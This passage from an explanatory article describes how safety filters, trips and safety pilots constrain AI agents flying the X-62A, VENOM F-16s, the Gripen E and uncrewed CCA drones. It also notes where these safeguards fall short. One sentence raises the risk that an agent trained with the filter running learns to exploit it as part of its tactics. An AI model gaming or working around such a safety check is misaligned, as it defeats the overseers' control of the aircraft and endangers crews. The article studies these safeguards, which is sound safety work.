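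The altitude tests had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. Starting just under 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. λ remained below 1 throughout, so he always had some control, and λ dropped quickly when he turned away from a limit.

The filter was less smooth when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The jet bobbed gently as control shifted between him and the backup maneuver. Singletary and colleagues say that giving the filter more authority near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but they preferred to leave the pilot more control. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary as the jet approached the floor. In their formula, lowering β would strengthen the filter near the floor but make it intervene even earlier.

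Another test used a geofence, a boundary that exists only in software. The pilot flew straight at it, and the filter banked the jet until it was flying alongside the boundary. He then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the boundary, but the filter kept the jet parallel to it.

The hardest tests combined the geofence, the altitude floor and the load limit. In one, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break the limits, and the jet at one point banked to 75 degrees. The load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a level turn at 75 degrees takes about 3.9 g. With a 4 g limit, the filter had almost no room to turn more tightly without descending. A filter has to check the limits together because a turn that avoids the geofence may need more g than the load limit allows.

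### What the guarantee covers

Singletary and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an aircraft that starts with a positive *h* will never break its limits. When *h* reaches zero, the filter sends only the backup command, and by the definition of *h*, the backup maneuver will keep the aircraft within its limits from there.

The proof applies to a simplified model that treats the jet as a point with zero angle of attack, assumes simple delays in roll and load factor, and ignores wind. The model also leaves out changes in airspeed, which the filter did not control. The designers cite work on drones and walking robots to argue that filters built on such models can still protect real machines. An earlier version of Guardrails stopped a small quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometers per hour before it crossed a geofence.

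Wind could make a real flight depart from the model. At 400 knots and 60 degrees of bank, a jet flying straight at a geofence takes about 19 seconds to turn parallel to it. In that time, a 60-knot wind blowing toward the fence would carry the jet roughly 1,900 feet farther than a model without wind predicts. The filter can update its prediction as the jet drifts, but if the backup turn always uses the same bank angle, the update may come too late for the turn to keep the jet from crossing the fence.

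*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a system that can supervise both people and AI, but a human pilot gave all the commands in these X-62A flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which was a demanding test of the filter but doesn't establish how it would work with an AI agent.

The proof would apply to an agent as long as its commands varied continuously with the aircraft's state, without jumps. A neural network can meet this condition and still change its commands very sharply after a small change in its inputs. A real actuator may follow sharp changes less accurately than the model assumes, which could make the overshoots larger.

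The corrections could also disrupt an agent that had learned to fly without the filter. Near a limit, the aircraft would no longer respond as it had in training, and the agent might keep commanding a harder turn. A team could train the agent with the filter running, but would then have to check that it hadn't learned to use the filter as part of its tactics.

### The alternative proposed for Have Leash

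Have Leash, the formation flight that Hobbs and colleagues analyzed but did not fly, would have used a different filter. Instead of blending two commands, it looks for the safe command closest to the one the agent requested. In simplified form, it chooses the command *u* that minimizes

‖*u*(agent) − *u*‖²

subject to

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*).

Here *h* is again a safety margin, and α(*h*) limits how quickly the margin can shrink. The limit gets stricter as *h* gets smaller, and at *h* = 0 the margin is not allowed to shrink at all.

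For example, suppose an agent must stay at least 1,000 feet from another aircraft and commands a closing speed of 150 feet per second. Let *h* be the distance beyond 1,000 feet, and let the filter allow *h* to shrink by at most 10 percent per second. The table compares this filter with a blending filter that uses the same β as before and a backup command to stop closing. The comparison assumes that closing speed can change immediately.

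| Distance | Closing speed, Have Leash filter | Closing speed, blending filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ft | 150 ft/s | 147 ft/s |
| 2,000 ft | 100 ft/s | 130 ft/s |
| 1,500 ft | 50 ft/s | 95 ft/s |
| 1,000 ft | 0 ft/s | 0 ft/s |

The Have Leash filter changes the agent's command only when the command conflicts with the rule, while the blending filter always changes it a little. Which is stricter near the limit depends on the numbers the engineers choose. The Have Leash rule in this example resembles the rule tying closing speed to distance that pilots suggested for Shield AI's agent. The pilots' rule only influenced the agent's training, but a filter would enforce it in flight.

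A real jet can't change its closing speed immediately. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a wingman at the minimum distance might be closing too fast to avoid a collision, so *h* must account for speed and for how hard the aircraft can maneuver. Guardrails does this by predicting the backup maneuver. Combining that prediction with the Have Leash method would require calculating how the whole predicted path changes with each of the eight quantities in the aircraft model. Singletary and colleagues chose blending partly to avoid this calculation.

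No flight test has shown that either filter can keep an agent away from another aircraft. One aim of Have Leash was to conduct the first full-scale flight test of a filter. Guardrails came close in 2024, but a human pilot flew its tests, which did not include avoiding another aircraft.

### A live sensor and new safety rules on the X-62A

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School ran two more test programs on the X-62A, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS. The public did not learn of them until August 4, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026).

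HAVE HEAT produced the 27 intercepts of a live T-38 that Lockheed Martin reported. In those intercepts, an infrared pod replaced the data link that had given ACE's agents their opponent's position.

Using a sensor makes it harder to keep the aircraft apart. A passive infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but has to estimate its distance indirectly. If the agent estimates 5,000 feet when the target is 4,000 feet away, the error is as large as the entire minimum separation that Shield AI describes for the earlier dogfights. A collision-avoidance filter that used the same estimate would have the same error, so it would need another source, such as a separate data link. It is unclear from the accounts of HAVE HEAT whether the aircraft had one for safety.

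The next upgrade will add a radar, which can measure distance directly. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* predicts that researchers will combine the radar's data with the infrared pod's. This could also help a monitor notice when one sensor is wrong.

HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to safeguards. It tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits that their users set, according to the Air Force's release on the two programs. It also put an outside company's agent on the aircraft. If the rules work independently of the agent, they could protect the aircraft from software whose design the test team doesn't know well.

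The published description doesn't include which limits the rules covered, whether they corrected the agent or disconnected it, or how often they were triggered. It is also unclear whether the rules had any connection to Guardrails.

The X-62A still had two people aboard. U.S. Air Force photos show the school's research director and a squadron commander leaving for a HAVE HEAT flight, and the same commander with a flight test engineer after a HAVE HOLIDAYS flight. The release says the teams finished all ground testing within three months, but it doesn't describe the safety approval for either program.

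### VENOM: ordinary F-16s with a pilot aboard

The VENOM program moves agents onto F-16s that were not built to test unusual control laws. Six of these jets are at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Svan (2026). They flew in June 2026 to check the modifications, and an agent first took control in flight in July.

DARPA says the conversion kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The kit also includes an automatic throttle, so the agent can control speed as well as direction.

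Leaving the core software alone preserves an important safeguard. If the kit sends the agent's requests through the F-16's normal flight computer, as seems likely, that computer will limit angle of attack and load factor as it does for a human pilot. The F-16's limits would allow up to 9 g, while VISTA's smaller envelope stopped at 6.8 g in the 2001 design. Nobody has described an equivalent of VISTA's trips on the VENOM jets, though the team may have added tighter limits.

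The higher limit matters because the agent could make the pilot monitoring it lose consciousness, leaving nobody able to switch it off. Pilots can brace before pulling 9 g themselves, but may not expect the pull when an agent is flying. A cap on load factor, or on how fast it can build up, would reduce this risk. Automatic ground collision avoidance could help if the pilot blacked out, but the public descriptions of VENOM don't cover whether it works while an agent is flying.

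The Air Force knew about the problem. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes tests planned in 2025 to confirm that the software could not exceed the flight envelope, whatever commands it received. Engineers planned to run the tests in an F-16 simulator with real hardware and to study how to keep aggressive maneuvers within what the pilot's body can withstand. The results are not public.

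The pilot may also be alone, like the test pilot taxiing out at the start of the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. On the X-62A, one person runs the autonomy equipment while the safety pilot watches the aircraft. A solo VENOM pilot has to do much of both jobs, although engineers on the ground can presumably help.

As on the X-62A, the pilot handles takeoff and landing himself. The early agent flights therefore tested the software only when the aircraft was high enough that he had time to recover from a mistake.

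The Air Force says months of ground testing covered the engines, the kit and the aircraft's airworthiness. It doesn't give the risk level for the flights or say who approved them. DARPA hasn't named the companies that supplied the agents.

VENOM provides the aircraft for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program, which aims to develop agents for fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA has put more than $132 million into AIR, according to Aerospace America. The planned flights start with dogfighting and one-on-one fights at longer distances, then progress to two-against-two and four-against-four fights. Agents will also face electronic warfare, such as jamming, and simulated missiles.

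These fights will make separation much harder to monitor. Two aircraft form one pair that could collide, four form six pairs, and eight form 28. If every aircraft in a four-against-four fight is real, each pilot has to keep track of seven others, some too far away to see. Pilots cannot reasonably be the main protection against collision, so the AIR team will need automatic monitoring, widely spaced altitudes or some simulated aircraft. According to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, DARPA plans to expand gradually from single-aircraft flights.

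Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who by then managed AIR at DARPA, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that all earlier research on AI air combat had used some kind of simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences. VENOM's agents, he said, will have the same sensors and the same gaps in their knowledge as pilots. His description of earlier research fits ACE but is too broad, because a HAVE HEAT agent had already used a live sensor in April. That agent was flying an intercept, though, which is much simpler than the fights planned for AIR.

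### A different approach in the Gripen E

In 2025, Sweden's Saab tested an AI agent directly on a modern fighter, the Gripen E. The company announced in June that Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, had controlled the aircraft in three flights involving combat beyond visual range. The opponent in the last flight was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was aboard the Gripen E.

Saab designed the Gripen E's computers to keep flight-critical software separate from tactical software, so engineers can change the second without touching the first. This separation gives some of the same protection as VENOM's unchanged core software. If the agent ran on the tactical side, its commands would still have to pass through the jet's normal flight controls.

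Fighting beyond visual range also gives the safety pilot more time to react. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two jets 20 miles apart are a minute from meeting, while the ACE jets were about a second apart at their closest. Separating the software does not prevent a collision, so the pilot's attention and the distance between the aircraft still matter.

### Aircraft with nobody aboard

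The Air Force is testing two designs for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) describes the YFQ-44A's flying as semi-autonomous. Neither aircraft is known to have flown with an ACE-style agent in control. DARPA plans to pass agents from AIR to the CCA program later, according to Aerospace America, so the CCA program's safeguards will matter for those agents.

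On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says the aircraft was a total loss and nobody was hurt. It crashed because the autopilot miscalculated its weight and center of gravity.

An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and center of gravity to predict how it will respond. If the aircraft is 10 percent heavier than the autopilot is set for, a command meant to produce 1 g produces only about 0.91 g, and the aircraft begins to sink unless the autopilot corrects for it. An error in the center of gravity can make the nose rise or fall more readily than expected. General Atomics hasn't blamed a learned agent, but a learned agent would depend on the same autopilot.

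This fault would be much harder to protect against than the ones VISTA's trips catch. On the X-62A, the normal F-16 control laws take over when the experimental software fails. The YFQ-42A's autopilot seems to have been part of the basic system that keeps the aircraft flying, so disconnecting an agent and falling back on the autopilot would not have helped. VENOM avoids this problem by keeping the F-16's proven software, but the designers of a new drone have to develop their own.

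The crash also happened in a phase of flight that agents on the X-62A never had to handle, because the safety pilot flew the takeoffs and landings. A drone has to take off and land without a pilot aboard, at heights where there is little time to recover.

A General Atomics spokesman told EurAsian Times (2026) that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". That is fair if the safeguards were meant to protect people, but they did not save the aircraft. A team can accept the crash of an uncrewed aircraft over empty desert, but not of a crewed X-62A or VENOM F-16. Col. Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force similarly told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the program's decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations.

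The YFQ-42A resumed flights in May after a six-week pause, a software change and a joint review by the Air Force and General Atomics, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The drone's autopilot had to be right before the next takeoff, whereas engineers in the December 2022 X-62A flights could fly a revised agent within hours, with a working fallback if the agent performed badly.

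The argument for accepting a crash is weaker when the drone flies near people. By September 2026, the General Atomics aircraft was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). The drone has to keep its distance from them without a safety pilot of its own. If it turned toward a fighter, the fighter's pilot might be the only person able to move out of the way.

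In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he gave it high-level orders, which its onboard software interpreted and carried out. The article doesn't describe any safeguards on the drone.

This is close to the division of labor DARPA intended for ACE, but it doesn't make the F-22 pilot a safety pilot. He has his own jet to fly and can't feel what the drone is doing. His orders also depend on a radio link and on the software that may be at fault. To stop a faulty drone reliably, he or someone on the ground would need a separate command that the software couldn't block. The drone would also need a safe response to a lost link, such as flying to an agreed area and circling there.

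Real weapons add another demand because launching one changes an aircraft's weight and center of gravity at once. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the General Atomics aircraft, whose autopilot had miscalculated both quantities in April, had fired an air-to-air missile.

### Safeguards by aircraft

| Aircraft and tests | What gave the commands | Automatic protection | Who could take over | Source |
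|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, ACE, 2022–2023 | Agents | VISTA's safety trips, with F-16 control laws as fallback | Safety pilot in the rear seat | The Air Current, Breaking Defense |
| X-62A, Guardrails, 2024 | Human pilot | Filter for load factor, altitude and geofence | Pilot aboard | Singletary and colleagues |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, 2026 | Agents | New rules for user-set limits, tested in HAVE HOLIDAYS | Crew of two | U.S. Air Force |
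| VENOM F-16s, 2026 | Agents | F-16's core software, unchanged | Pilot in the cockpit | DARPA |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Helsing's agent | Probably the jet's normal flight controls | Safety pilot aboard | Saab |
| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Onboard software, with orders from an F-22 pilot in one YFQ-44A test | None described in Stassis's account of the F-22 test | Nobody aboard | Stassis |
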